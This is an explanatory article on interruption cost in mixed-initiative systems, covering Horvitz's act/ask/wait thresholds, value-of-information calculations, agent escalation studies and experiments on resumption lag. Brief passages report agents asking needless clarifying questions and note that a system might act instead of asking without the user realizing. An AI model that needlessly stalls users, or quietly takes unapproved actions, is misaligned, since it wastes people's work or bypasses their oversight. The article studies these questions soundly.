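# When a system should interrupt a person: interruption cost and attention-sensitive querying

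## Why asking a person has a price

An office worker in London is writing a report when her software assistant reaches an instruction she left that morning to book a call with a colleague in Helsinki "at four". Helsinki is two hours ahead, so she may mean four o'clock London time or four o'clock Helsinki time, which is two in London. The assistant can book the likelier time, ask her which she meant, or do nothing until she raises it herself. Her answer would take only one word, but to give it she has to stop mid-paragraph and then find her way back into the report, which is what she wanted to spend the afternoon on. Research on interruption cost and attention-sensitive querying studies when a machine should interrupt a person and when it should act alone or stay silent.

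The assistant is a mixed-initiative system, meaning that either the person or the machine may take the next step in a shared task. A query is any request it makes for her input. A clarifying question, such as "Four in London or four in Helsinki?", is a query about what the person wants or knows. An approval request asks permission for a specific action, such as sending the finished invitation to a client. It goes to an overseer, a person responsible for checking what an agent does and stopping it if necessary. The overseer is often the user, but in a company it may be someone else. An alert draws attention to information, for example that the Helsinki colleague has declined, and may need no answer.

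### Where the problem came from

The economist Herbert Simon argued in a 1971 essay on organisations, extracted at length in Conversable Economist's *Economics of Information Overload* (2015), that information consumes the attention of the people who receive it. A world rich in information is therefore short of attention, just as a world rich in rabbits is short of lettuce. Most of the burden of a message falls on the recipient. Simon suggested that friends work out what the New York Times cost them, including the time they spent reading it, and reported that the result alarmed them, though not enough to make them cancel. In his view, a computer reduces the demand on an organisation's attention only "if it listens and thinks more than it speaks". The burden of a query is especially lopsided because software can send one with almost no effort, so nothing limits how often it asks unless a designer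 makes it take the recipient's attention into account.

In the 1990s computer scientists argued about how much of a person's work software should take over. Ben Shneiderman of the University of Maryland advocated direct manipulation, interfaces in which people point at visible objects and see the effect at once. Pattie Maes of the MIT Media Laboratory built interface agents, programs that learn a user's habits and act on the user's behalf. They debated at two conferences in 1997, and *Direct Manipulation vs Interface Agents* (1997) prints excerpts.

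Maes argued that people eventually have to delegate because the tasks they handle by computer keep multiplying while their attention stays limited. Kasbah, one of the agents from the MIT group, traded second-hand goods. An owner could tell it to ask $12 for a CD, accept no less than $9 and take up to two months, and it would then negotiate without coming back for instructions. Shneiderman argued that people can take responsibility for what a system does only if they understand it and can predict the effect of their own actions. Operators in cockpits and nuclear control rooms tend to switch off automation they cannot predict.

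Maes conceded that the approaches were complementary and that users must be able to bypass an agent, while Shneiderman accepted adaptive software as long as it stayed beneath a predictable interface. Maes pointed out that part of the disagreement came from their examples. Shneiderman designed for professionals working with orderly data, whereas Maes designed for casual users of the Web and had picked tasks where a mistake, such as suggesting the wrong page, does little harm. Neither had a rule for when an agent should stop and ask in the cases in between, where a mistake matters and the person is busy.

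Microsoft Research began a project called Lumière in 1993. It used Bayesian models, which revise probabilities as evidence comes in, to infer what someone using the Excel spreadsheet was trying to do and whether help would be welcome. Horvitz, Breese and colleagues report in *The Lumière Project* (1998) that the team ran "Wizard of Oz" studies, in which hidden people play the part of the software, before building the models. Experts in another room watched each subject's screen and typed advice, which the subject believed came from an experimental help system.

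Subjects read even poor advice carefully and began trying the features it mentioned. The experts took this as a sign that they had guessed right and sent more of the same advice, which took subjects further from what they needed to do. With practice, the experts gave less advice. The paper reports this as an observation, without times or error counts. Still, it suggests that measuring only the length of an interruption would miss some of the harm, because here the harm came from what people did afterwards.

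The resulting Excel prototype covered about 40 kinds of problem. It computed the probability that the user wanted help and, when that probability passed a level the user had set, opened a small window that did not take over the keyboard. If the user ignored the window, it closed with a short apology. In *Lumiere Project*, Eric Horvitz describes a slider on the window, marked in effect "bother me less" and "bother me more", that raised or lowered the level.

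In January 1997 a descendant of this work shipped in Microsoft Office 97 as the Office Assistant, the animated character that many people remember as a paper clip. It could reason about thousands of goals in each program, but Microsoft left out the part of the research that decided whether to interrupt. The Bayesian inference ran only when a user asked for help. A separate and fairly simple set of rules produced the unrequested tips, and Horvitz writes that the researchers worried when they heard of this plan that the tips would distract people. The Office Assistant is therefore only weak evidence against weighing the cost of an interruption, because the shipped version did not weigh it, and it is not evidence in favour either. This account also comes from the people whose design Microsoft had set aside.

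Two years later, in *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999), Horvitz started from the dispute over agents and proposed combining the two camps' methods. His example was LookOut, a prototype that offered to schedule meetings mentioned in email. One of the paper's twelve principles is that a system unsure of a user's intentions should be able to ask, while considering the cost of bothering the user needlessly. Another is that the system should consider waiting for a less distracting moment.

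The Attentional User Interface project, at Microsoft Research in the same years, applied this thinking to alerts. Horvitz, Kadie and colleagues describe attention as "a rare commodity and critical currency" in *Models of Attention in Computing and Communication* (2003). Their Priorities system estimated how urgent each incoming email was and how long the user would probably take to see it without an alert. It used these estimates to compute the expected cost of the delay, then weighed that against the cost of interrupting to decide whether to send an alert.

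### What an answer is worth

The Helsinki call illustrates the arithmetic, which comes from decision theory. Suppose the assistant's best guess, four o'clock in London, is right with probability 0.7. On a scale that can also measure the user's time, a right booking is worth 10, a wrong one is worth −10, and leaving the calendar alone is worth 0. The expected utility of a choice is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability. Booking on the best guess has an expected utility of 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 10 = 4. If the user first gives a correct answer, the booking is sure to be right, so its expected utility is 10. The difference of 6 is the value of information, which is how much the expected outcome improves if the assistant learns the fact before choosing. The assistant should ask only if the interruption cost is less than 6.

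*Value of Information* (2026), a framework for language-model agents, writes the same calculation for any number of possible intentions. The agent keeps a probability for each thing the user might want and finds the action with the highest expected utility. Call that figure V(now). For each candidate question q, it then goes through the possible answers y. It revises its probabilities as each answer would require, finds the best action again, and averages the results according to how likely each answer is:

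VoI(q) = Σ p(y) × V(after y) − V(now)

The agent subtracts c, the cost of asking the person, from this amount. It asks the question with the highest remainder, or acts at once if no remainder is positive. In the Helsinki case, the formula simplifies to the probability of being wrong times the gap between a right and a wrong booking, 0.3 × 20 = 6.

That 6 is the most an answer could be worth. *The Value of Information and Stochastic Programming*, an article on planning under uncertainty, notes that no survey or investigation can be worth more than the expected value of perfect information, and real answers are seldom perfect. *Proactive Service Agents* (2026) adds that an answer's information value cannot be positive if it doesn't change the system's beliefs, what the system has authority to do, or the value of its later actions. Suppose the Helsinki colleague is free only at four London time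 and any other booking would fail. The assistant then has no reason to ask which time the user meant, even if it has no idea.

A designer who wants to apply the rule has to supply five quantities:

- the probability that the system's guess is wrong
- the stakes, meaning what a right action gains and a wrong one loses
- the cost of the interruption
- the cost of delay while the system waits for an answer
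- the reliability of the answer

The value of the answer has to exceed the cost of the interruption. Varying the other factors one at a time in the Helsinki example shows how much each can change that value.

| Change to the example | Acting now | Acting on the answer | Value of the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 10 | 6 |
| The guess is right with probability 0.95 | 9 | 10 | 1 |
| A wrong booking costs only 1, because it is easy to undo | 6.7 | 10 | 3.3 |
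| The answer comes late, when a right booking is worth only 7 | 4 | 7 | 3 |
| The user's answer is right nine times in ten | 4 | 8 | 4 |
| The user's answer is right seven times in ten | 4 | 4 | 0 |

The probability of error is usually the system's own estimate, and the rule is only as good as that estimate. If an assistant gives its guess a 0.95 chance of being right when the true chance is 0.7, it will value the answer at 1 instead of 6 and skip any question with an interruption cost above 1. The problem is worse for approval requests, because an overseer is there partly to catch mistakes that the agent does not expect to make.

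The row on undoing a booking shows that a designer can sometimes avoid the question by making errors easier to undo. The assistant could hold both times provisionally and let the user delete one when the report is done. Horvitz similarly recommends that software do less, but do it correctly, when it is uncertain. When LookOut could not identify a meeting's exact time, it opened the calendar to the right week and left the rest to the user.

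A designer may overlook the reliability of answers by assuming that people know what they want. Someone interrupted in the middle of a sentence may click whatever makes the box go away. In this example, a reply that is no more accurate than the system's guess is worthless, however easy it is to get. The same applies when an overseer approves requests without reading them, which becomes more likely with approval fatigue, the decline in scrutiny as similar requests pile up.

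The interruption cost is the hardest of the five to observe. It depends on what the person is doing, and the software has only indirect signs of this, such as typing, the calendar or sounds in the room. Costs must also be on the same scale as benefits so that the system can subtract them. One attentional-interface system used dollars, with default interruption costs that users could adjust with sliders. This leaves users to judge how much a minute of broken concentration is worth.

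Some answers help with more than one decision. If the user replies that "four" always means her local time, and ten such bookings come up in a year with the same odds and stakes, the reply is worth up to 60, well above the question's cost of 8. The calculation for a single booking leaves out these later gains. *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (2026) includes them by treating queries as costly but able to improve later decisions. People seem to make a similar trade-off when they talk to one another. *Act or Clarify?* (2026) models human clarification questions as a balance between caution and the pressure to act, using expected regret, which is how much worse a choice is likely to turn out than the best one available.

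### Agents that work for hours

Language-model agents have made the question of when to interrupt urgent again, because an agent that works for hours must often decide whether to ask a user who is busy elsewhere, and a wrong guess early on can spoil the work built on it. The models behind these agents are also improving quickly. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reports that public models are quickly getting better at skills that matter for AI research, and that this progress is becoming harder to measure.

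Most stretches of unattended work are still short. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that the median turn in Claude Code, the company's coding agent, lasted about 45 seconds. A turn runs from when the agent starts work to when it stops. But the longest turns were growing quickly, with the 99.9th percentile rising from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026.

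Anthropic also had Claude classify why the agent stopped in a sample of 500,000 completed turns. In 35% of cases it stopped to offer the user a choice between approaches, in 13% to clarify a vague or incomplete request, and in 11% to get approval or confirmation before acting. Clarifying questions were more than twice as common on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. This suggests the agent has some ability to recognize when a task is too hard for it, but Anthropic acknowledges that some of the questions may be unnecessary and that the agent may stop at the wrong moments. Having a person approve every step becomes less practical as the number of steps grows.

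More computation does not reliably help either. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on ambiguous questions and on planning household tasks to suit a user's preferences. Ordinary reasoning agents asked fewer clarifying questions as their reasoning effort increased, and they failed to adapt their questions to the request.

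## Setting thresholds for acting, asking and staying silent

A designer who does not trust an agent to judge when to ask can give it an explicit rule. The standard one comes from Horvitz, who built it into the scheduling prototype LookOut and published it in 1999. Under this rule, the agent provides a service, asks first, or does nothing, depending on the probability that the user wants the service.

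LookOut ran alongside Microsoft's Outlook email program. Whenever the user opened a message, a text classifier estimated the probability that the user would want to look at the calendar or book an appointment because of it. Horvitz trained the classifier, a linear support vector machine, on about 1,000 messages, half of them relevant to the calendar. If the probability was high, LookOut opened the calendar with a draft appointment filled in. If it was middling, LookOut asked whether the user wanted this, and if it was low, LookOut did nothing.

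In one of LookOut's modes, an animated character asked the question aloud and listened for replies such as "sure" or "go away". If the user ignored it, the character made an apologetic gesture and disappeared. Its waiting time depended on the probability that the user wanted help, and it stayed longer if it heard a "hmmm". Horvitz also recorded how long several users spent on a message before opening the calendar. They spent more time on longer messages, up to a point, and LookOut delayed its offers to match.

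Those timings are the only user data in the paper. It reports no controlled trial, so it cannot show whether LookOut helped people arrange meetings faster or with less annoyance. Horvitz demonstrated the system in a national television commercial in 1998, but Microsoft never shipped it, according to Mutlu's university lecture on interaction design, *AI as Design Material*. Mutlu still teaches the rule in that lecture, under the names Act, Ask and Wait.

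### Acting or doing nothing

Call the user's possible goal G, here "schedule something from this email", and the evidence E, here the text of the message. The classifier supplies p(G|E), the probability of the goal given the evidence, or p for short. If the system can only act (A) or not act (¬A), there are four possible outcomes, because the user either has the goal or does not (¬G). Horvitz gives each outcome a utility, written u(A,G) for acting when the user has the goal, u(A,¬G) for acting when the user does not, and so on. The expected utilities of the two choices are then:

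EU(act) = p × u(A,G) + (1 − p) × u(A,¬G)

EU(do nothing) = p × u(¬A,G) + (1 − p) × u(¬A,¬G)

The expected values of acting and of doing nothing are both straight lines when plotted against p, the probability that the user wants the action. The line for acting rises from the value of an unwanted action to the value of a wanted one. The line for doing nothing usually falls, because silence is fine when the user wants nothing but a loss when the user wants help. The lines cross at a probability Horvitz calls p*, and the system should act only when p is above it.

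Setting the two expressions equal gives p* directly. Let the harm of an unwanted action be u(¬A,¬G) − u(A,¬G), and the harm of missed help be u(A,G) − u(¬A,G). Then:

p* = harm of an unwanted action / (harm of an unwanted action + harm of missed help)

The threshold p* depends only on the ratio of the harm from an unwanted action to the harm from missed help. It is 0.5 if the two harms are equal and 0.9 if an unwanted action is nine times as bad. Context changes this ratio, so p* is higher when the user is concentrating on other work and an unrequested calendar would be more disruptive, and lower when the user is in a hurry and would lose more from missed help.

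### Adding the question

Asking, which Horvitz calls dialogue (D), adds two outcomes and a third line. A question usually bothers the user less than an unwanted action, so u(D,¬G) is above u(A,¬G). When the user does want the service, being asked first is a little worse than simply getting it, so u(D,G) is below u(A,G). The line for asking is therefore flatter than the line for acting, and if it is high enough, it passes above the point where the other two cross.

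The following utilities are invented, on a scale where the best outcome is worth 1.

| | User wants to schedule (G) | User does not (¬G) |
|---|---|---|
| Open the calendar (A) | 1 | 0 |
| Ask first (D) | 0.85 | 0.7 |
| Do nothing (¬A) | 0.3 | 0.9 |

With these numbers, acting is worth p, doing nothing is worth 0.9 − 0.6p, and asking is worth 0.7 + 0.15p. If the system can't ask, it should act when p is above 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.7), or about 0.56. If it can ask, there are two thresholds. Asking becomes better than doing nothing at about p = 0.27, where 0.7 + 0.15p = 0.9 − 0.6p, and acting becomes better than asking at about p = 0.82, where p = 0.7 + 0.15p. Between these thresholds, the system should ask. For an email with p = 0.5, for example, asking is worth about 0.78, doing nothing 0.6, and acting 0.5.

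Now suppose the user is busy, and the designer lowers both dialogue utilities by 0.2, to 0.65 and 0.5. The thresholds become 0.53 and 0.59, so the system rarely asks. At a probability of 0.5, it now stays silent instead of asking, as the designer presumably intended. But at 0.7, where it also used to ask, it now opens the calendar without asking, despite a 30% chance that the user doesn't want it. If the designer lowers both dialogue utilities by another 0.03, the system never asks.

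For a calendar window this may be tolerable. If the action were one that nobody could reverse, such as sending a confidential file to a client, a wrong one might be worth −4 instead of 0. The upper threshold then returns to about 0.93 even though the user is still busy. (Horvitz uses a scale from 0 to 1, but the thresholds depend only on differences between utilities, so the −4 could be rescaled to fit.)

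| Situation | Do nothing below | Act above |
|---|---|---|
| User free | 0.27 | 0.82 |
| User busy: asking is worth 0.2 less | 0.53 | 0.59 |
| User busy, and a wrong action is irreversible | 0.53 | 0.93 |
| User busy: asking and acting are both worth 0.2 less | 0.53 | 0.82 |

In the last row, acting disturbs the user as much as asking does, because both open a window. The disturbance cancels out when the two are compared, so the upper threshold doesn't change. The danger is therefore greatest with software that acts quietly in the background, where a question is the only thing the user would notice.

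A designer who raises the cost of asking should therefore also estimate the cost of wrong actions. Turning down the "bother me less" slider on Microsoft's Excel prototype produced fewer offers of help, because the system could only offer help or stay silent. If a system can also act, the same slider might cause the system to guess instead of asking, without the user realizing.

### The twelve principles and the case for direct manipulation

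The thresholds implement only some of Horvitz's twelve principles. Mutlu groups all twelve under four questions for a designer, which makes the purpose of the others clearer.

| Designer's question | Horvitz's principles |
|---|---|
| Is it worth acting? | Automate only where this adds real value (1); choose actions by weighing costs, benefits and uncertainty (4) |
| Do I know enough? | Allow for uncertainty about the user's goals (2); use dialogue to settle the uncertainties that matter (5); do less when less certain (8) |
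| Is the timing right? | Consider the user's attention (3); keep wrong guesses cheap (7); behave politely (10) |
| Can the user stay in control? | Make the service easy to start and stop (6); let the user refine results (9); remember recent interactions (11); keep learning from the user (12) |

Principles 6 and 7 address the strongest objection to the approach, which is that good controls make guessing unnecessary. If people can call up a service instantly and reverse anything they dislike, software has little reason to predict what they want. In his debate with Maes, Shneiderman argued for rapid, reversible actions whose effects appear within a tenth of a second. He showed a chart of about 4,700 young offenders' cases on which odd lines of dots stood out. The dots were drug arrests that had all entered the system on one day, and he doubted that anyone could program an agent to anticipate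 the patterns people notice in such a chart.

Horvitz accepts much of this. He warns against using complex reasoning to make up for a poor interface, and LookOut always kept an icon on the screen that users could click to start it. Users could also run it in a manual mode, in which a red tick on the icon showed when it would have acted, and hovering over the icon showed what it would have done. But he argues that automation saves work. Without LookOut, the user had to open the calendar, find the day, and enter the time and subject. Even when LookOut guessed wrong, it usually left the user near the right place in the calendar.

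The example above illustrates both sides of this argument. If one click brings up the calendar, missing the help does little harm, and u(¬A,G) might rise from 0.3 to 0.8. The system should then stay silent up to a probability of 0.80, and it has almost no reason to ask. If instead one click undoes an unwanted appointment, u(A,¬G) might rise from 0 to 0.6, and the system should act at any probability above 0.40. With both improvements, asking is never the best choice, and a single threshold at 0.60 separates silence from action. Good controls thus remove the need for most questions, as Shneiderman's argument suggests, but the system can still help somewhat by guessing.

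The model leaves out Shneiderman's other concern, predictability. LookOut might open the calendar for one message and ask about a very similar one because their probabilities fell on opposite sides of a threshold the user could not see. None of the six utilities accounts for the harm of not knowing what the software will do next. Shneiderman ended the debate by pleading for studies of real users doing real tasks, and the LookOut paper did not include one.

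### What the thresholds take for granted

The rule works only if the probabilities are calibrated. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) gives the usual definition: among all the predictions made with confidence p, a fraction p are correct. Horvitz does not report checking this for LookOut, and there is some reason to worry because half the messages in its training set concerned scheduling. In an inbox where only one message in ten does, a classifier trained on that set will overstate the probability unless someone corrects for the difference. For an email scored at 0.82, just enough for LookOut to act in the first example, the corrected probability would be about 0.34.

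*Act or Escalate?* (DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju, 2026) studies the upper threshold, where a system chooses between acting and handing the decision to a person. If handing over always costs c and a wrong action costs w, the system should act when its chance of being right exceeds 1 − c/w. When an error costs four times as much as handing over, the threshold is 75%. Doubling the cost of handing over lowers it to 50%, which is the simplest form of the trap in the calendar example. Language models have their own calibration problems, and DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju also prove that a constant bias in a system's confidence raises the expected cost, whether the system is overconfident or underconfident.

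DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju then gave eight models real decisions to predict, such as whether a lender had approved a loan, and told them how accurate a simple statistical rule was in such cases. Each model had to choose between acting on its prediction and escalating to a human. The stated accuracy at which a model escalated half the time ranged from 53% for GPT-5-mini to more than 100% for two others, meaning that their fitted escalation rate stayed above half even at 100% accuracy. Neither a model's size nor its family predicted this threshold. When the researchers removed the accuracy statement and inferred each model's view of its own accuracy from how often it escalated, the models were overconfident in 66% of the 304 combinations of model and condition.

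Telling a model the costs helped in some cases. At a cost ratio of four to one, Qwen3.5-9B made the right choice 62% of the time without the costs and 64% with them. When it could also reason at length, it reached 79%. GPT-5-mini went from 65% to 76% with the costs alone, and to 87% with more reasoning as well. Training Qwen on worked calculations raised its score to 100%, even on a kind of decision it had not seen in training. The trained model could do the threshold arithmetic, but it still took the probability it needed, its own accuracy, from the prompt. Without that figure it made one up, and its score fell to about 84%.

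Separate software could apply the threshold instead. In *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) let models answer or decline exam questions. A right answer earned one point, declining earned none, and a wrong answer carried a stated penalty. At a penalty of 10, a model should answer only if it is at least 91% confident. The models still answered almost everything as the penalty rose to 100, and telling them to use their own confidence made almost no difference. When the researchers applied the threshold to each model's stated confidence outside the model, scores improved for all ten models on the hardest test.

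Even so, every model's average score on that test stayed below zero at the high penalties, whereas declining every question would have scored zero. The outside rule corrected the models' decisions but still relied on their overconfident estimates. Newer models have since overtaken those in both studies, so the exact figures will be out of date, but a designer can still use the same method to measure a new model's threshold before relying on it.

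Horvitz's derivation also treats each message as a single decision, in which doing nothing is final. In practice, a silent system can keep watching. If the user starts typing "Tuesday works for me", the system learns the goal without asking and can still help. *Proactive Service Agents* calls this the option value of waiting and models the exchange as a sequence of decisions, each of which changes the information available for the next. In the calendar example, suppose that waiting a minute would always reveal the goal, and that late help is worth 0.8. The lower threshold then rises from 0.27 to 0.80, as it does with one-click invocation, and the system should wait in most of the cases where it would otherwise have asked.

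The same survey, *Proactive Service Agents*, treats permission differently from cost. The system keeps a record of what the user has authorised and chooses only among the actions that record allows. Only verified consent can change the record, so confidence that the user would agree is not enough. In a pure threshold model, by contrast, a high enough probability justifies any action, including the irreversible one above at 0.93.

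The dialogue utilities also assume that the user knows the answer and gives it. If one reply in ten is wrong, asking in the original example loses value in both columns, and the range in which the system should ask narrows from 0.27–0.82 to 0.38–0.73. The system then acts without asking more often, because the user's replies are a less useful check.

No reply is harder to interpret. LookOut treated silence as a refusal. Mutlu gives the Apple Watch as an example of the opposite choice. It asks a wearer who seems to have fallen whether they are all right, and calls the emergency services if they don't answer within 60 seconds. A needless call is embarrassing, but a missed one could be fatal, so calling is the sensible default.

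Finally, someone has to specify the utilities. LookOut came with default values, which users could change, or they could set the two thresholds directly. Horvitz points out that setting a threshold directly implies a judgement about utilities. If the software can't ask, a person who wants it to act only when it is at least 90% sure that help is wanted is treating an unwanted action as nine times as bad as missed help.

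Many current agents use a cut-off that doesn't depend on the stakes. In a prompt from *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026), the model rates how much the request leaves open from 0 to 1, and must ask if the score reaches a fixed value. That value is the same whether the uncertainty is about the colour of a mug or the recipient of a payment. *Value of Information* calls fixed confidence thresholds brittle because designers must retune them for each task.

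### Thresholds for proactive agents

Recent work on proactive agents, which offer help before anyone asks, has returned to thresholds that designers derive from costs. Fu, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *PRISM*, estimate two probabilities at each moment: that the user needs help, and that the user would accept an offer. The agent speaks if

p(accept) ≥ C(false alarm) / (C(false alarm) + p(need) × C(missed help))

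where each C is a cost. This is Horvitz's p* with the harm of missed help scaled down when the need is doubtful. If missed help costs twice as much as a false alarm, an agent that is sure of the need should speak at a 33% chance of acceptance. If the probability of need is only 0.1, it should wait for 83%. When the estimate falls within 0.1 of the threshold, PRISM runs a slower round of reasoning before it decides, which happened in about 11% of cases.

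PRISM has no separate option of asking, though an offer that the user can refuse serves much the same purpose as LookOut's question. The rule therefore sets only the lower threshold, between silence and an offer, and does not determine when an agent may act without asking.

Fu and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model, and tested it on ProactiveBench, a set of recorded events from coding, writing and daily life. Their main measure was F1, which combines the share of the agent's offers that were wanted with the share of suitable moments at which it made an offer.

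| System | F1 | Share of offers that were unwanted |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier specialised model (Qwen2-7B-Proactive) | 66.5% | 50.2% |
| Qwen3-8B without PRISM | 73.3% | 26.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1, the model that taught PRISM | 83.3% | 27.6% |
| PRISM | 86.6% | 22.9% |

PRISM made fewer than half as many unwanted offers as the earlier specialised model. Much of that difference came from its newer base model, which already made far fewer unwanted offers before any training. PRISM's training mainly raised the share of suitable moments caught, from 74% to 99%, while keeping unwanted offers low.

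Fu and colleagues applied three thresholds to the untrained model, whose probabilities had not been calibrated. A fixed threshold of 0.5 reached an F1 of 80.7%, compared with 70.3% for the threshold that varied with need and 46.8% for one based on costs alone. This may be the paper's most useful result for a designer. A formula that depends on the exact value of a probability does worse than a crude cut-off when that value is wrong, so the probabilities have to be calibrated before such a formula is used.

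The paper is also inconsistent about the threshold formula. An appendix describing the code gives a different version, with p(need) × C(missed help) in the numerator, which would make the agent more reluctant to speak as the need grew. Yet when the researchers raised the penalty for false alarms, the agent spoke less, which fits the derived formula but not the one in the appendix. Until someone checks the code, the scores are better evidence for the trained system as a whole than for its formula.

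Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Proactive Agents Need an LLM to Decide When to Act?*, used a small network instead of a language model to decide when to act. The network has about 1.2 million parameters and tracks which files, applications and web pages the user returns to. It calls the language model only when its score reaches 0.5. If the scores are calibrated, this threshold treats an unwanted offer and a missed one as equally bad. The network needed 11 milliseconds per event and raised F1 for all 14 language models they tried, by 16.7 points on average. When they kept everything else and called the language model at every event, F1 fell by only 3.2 points, so better timing explains only part of the gain, and most of it came from the prompt and from telling the model which files and pages mattered.

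The two sets of scores are not comparable because the papers used different prompts and automatic judges, although they share a benchmark. Without any help, Qwen3-8B made wanted offers 73% of the time in the tests by Fu and colleagues and 15% of the time in those by Liu and colleagues. Fu and colleagues compared their judge, a majority vote of three language models, with seven volunteers on 229 events and found 89% agreement. But the volunteers were labelling recordings rather than receiving offers during their own work, so the comparison could not measure how much an interruption would have disrupted them.

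Fu and colleagues acknowledge this, and add that their costs stay fixed even though missed help matters more as a deadline approaches and a false alarm matters less once a user is visibly stuck. They also warn that such a gate could suppress a critical security warning because the user seems unlikely to welcome it, and they recommend hard safety constraints that the cost calculation cannot override.

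## Measuring what an interruption costs

In Horvitz's rule, as in PRISM, the designer supplies a number for the interruption cost. Researchers have tried to measure this cost, and their results range from about half a second to nearly half an hour. Much of this range comes from differences in when they started and stopped timing.

Suppose the assistant's question about the Helsinki call reaches the office worker while she is writing a paragraph of her report. A sound alerts her, and she types to the end of her sentence before looking up. Psychologists call the time between the alert and her switch to the question the interruption lag. Answering the question is the secondary task. After answering, she has to find her place again, and the time until her first new step in the report is the resumption lag. She may then make a mistake she would otherwise have avoided, such as repeating a point.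 She may also check her email before going back to the report, since she has already stopped writing.

### Why it takes time to pick up a task

The usual explanation of the resumption lag is the memory-for-goals model, which the psychologists Erik Altmann and Gregory Trafton published in 2002. *The Effect of Interruption Duration and Demand on Resuming Suspended Goals* (Monk, Trafton and Boehm-Davis, 2008) describes and tests the model. Each goal has a level of activation, and the person acts on the most active one. A goal's activation is higher if the person has used it recently or often. When another task takes over, the suspended goal loses activation, quickly at first and then more slowly. The lower its activation, the longer the person takes to retrieve it.

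The model predicts that longer interruptions will lengthen the resumption lag, with each extra second adding less than the one before. A demanding secondary task should lengthen it further, because it leaves no attention for rehearsing the suspended goal. Cues associated with the goal, such as a cursor blinking after the last word, should make the goal easier to retrieve. Monk and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which cues and the length of the interruption lag affected how quickly people resumed.

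In the paper's own experiments, students programmed a simulated video recorder by clicking buttons for the time, day and channel of a show. Every few seconds the recorder disappeared, and the students followed a moving aeroplane symbol with the mouse until the recorder came back. In the first experiment, 12 students had interruptions of 3, 8 or 13 seconds. Their first click after an interruption took 1.55 seconds on average, whereas clicks in uninterrupted sessions came 0.95 seconds apart. The difference, 0.6 seconds, is the paper's estimate of the interruption cost.

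A second experiment, with another 12 students, extended the interruptions to 58 seconds. The average lags closely followed a logarithmic curve, where t is the length of the interruption in seconds:

resumption lag in milliseconds = 1,032 + 189 × ln(t)

This gives 1.24 seconds after a 3-second interruption, 1.52 after 13 seconds and 1.80 after 58. Each doubling of the interruption's length adds about 0.13 seconds. Monk and colleagues say the curve flattens at roughly 15 to 25 seconds. An influential 1989 study by Gillie and Broadbent used interruptions of 30 seconds and 2.75 minutes, both past that range, which may be why it concluded that length alone did not matter.

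The third experiment varied what 36 students did during the interruption.

| Secondary task | Average resumption lag | Extra lag per second of interruption | Returns to the wrong step |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (blank screen) | 1.32 s | 11 ms | 2% |
| Following the aeroplane | 1.61 s | 13 ms | 1% |
| Comparing each spoken letter with the one before | 1.79 s | 39 ms | 6% |

As the model predicts, students were slowest to resume and made the most errors with the letter task, which left little room for rehearsal. Even students who looked at a blank screen took longer to resume after longer interruptions, so rehearsal did not fully preserve their memory of the goal. For a designer, this suggests that how much thought a question requires may matter more than how long it stays on the screen.

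The experiments did not test cues, because the recorder always reappeared with the cursor where the student had left it. The suspended goal was also very simple, usually the next button to click. The office worker has to recover a half-formed argument, so half a second is probably close to the least time she would lose to an interruption.

### Errors after a few seconds

Time is a poor guide to how much an interruption harms someone working through a fixed sequence of steps. Altmann, Trafton and Hambrick (2014), in *Momentary Interruptions Can Derail the Train of Thought*, had 300 students repeat a seven-step procedure whose order spelled UNRAVEL. For U, the student judged whether a character was underlined or italic; for N, whether a letter was near the start of the alphabet; for R, whether a character was red or yellow. Every display allowed all seven judgements, so nothing on the screen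 showed which step came next. About once every six steps, a box appeared and the student had to type a few characters into it.

Interruptions averaging 4.4 seconds raised the rate of wrong steps from 1.8% to 5.8%. Interruptions averaging 2.8 seconds, about as long as one step of the procedure, raised it from 2.0% to 4.3%. The increase occurred only on the first step after the interruption. Students were no more likely to misjudge a colour or a letter once they had chosen the right step, which suggests that they had lost their place but not their concentration in general. After the longer interruptions, they were more likely to repeat the step they had just done than to skip one.

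Response times barely changed. The first step after a longer interruption took 3.04 seconds instead of 2.73, and the first step after a shorter one took no longer than usual. But the shorter interruptions doubled the error rate, so a designer who measured only time would have missed the harm they did.

These error rates do not transfer directly to office work. The experimenters told students who scored above 90% to go faster, which probably led to more errors. Altmann and colleagues also note that earlier studies mostly found delays but no extra errors, perhaps because their displays let people work out where they had left off. Good cues may therefore turn a possible error into a short delay. Where cues are poor, the error can be serious. Monk and colleagues cite US investigations that partly blamed interrupted preflight checklists for air crashes in 1968 and 1987.

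### Working faster under more stress

People can also make up for lost time. In *The Cost of Interrupted Work*, Mark, Gudith and Klocke (2008) asked 48 people, most of them German university students, to answer email as the personnel manager of a craft-supply company. Each person answered one batch of 12 emails undisturbed and two batches while a "supervisor" telephoned or sent an instant message every two minutes. In one interrupted batch, the supervisor's questions were about personnel. In the other, they were about unrelated matters, such as how many hot dogs to order for 240 employees.

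| | No interruptions | Personnel questions | Unrelated questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minutes spent on the email | 22.8 | 20.3 | 20.6 |
| Average errors | 1.94 | 1.93 | 1.84 |
| Words per email | 31.5 | 29.2 | 30.2 |
| Stress, out of 20 | 6.9 | 9.5 | 9.1 |
| Frustration, out of 20 | 4.7 | 6.6 | 6.5 |
| Effort, out of 20 | 9.5 | 11.0 | 11.5 |

The minutes exclude time spent with the supervisor, so interrupted people did not necessarily finish sooner overall. They spent about 10% less time on the emails themselves and made no more errors. They also wrote 4% to 7% fewer words, which explains some of the time saved. Mark and colleagues suggest that people who expect interruptions compensate by working faster and writing less, but become more stressed as a result. They also raise the possibility that each interruption slowed people down immediately afterwards, but that faster work between interruptions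 hid the delay.

The video-recorder experiment shows a similar pattern. Students clicked every 0.51 seconds between interruptions, compared with every 0.95 seconds when nobody interrupted them. Their first click after an interruption therefore took about a second longer than their other clicks in the interrupted sessions, rather than the 0.6 seconds found by comparing it with uninterrupted work.

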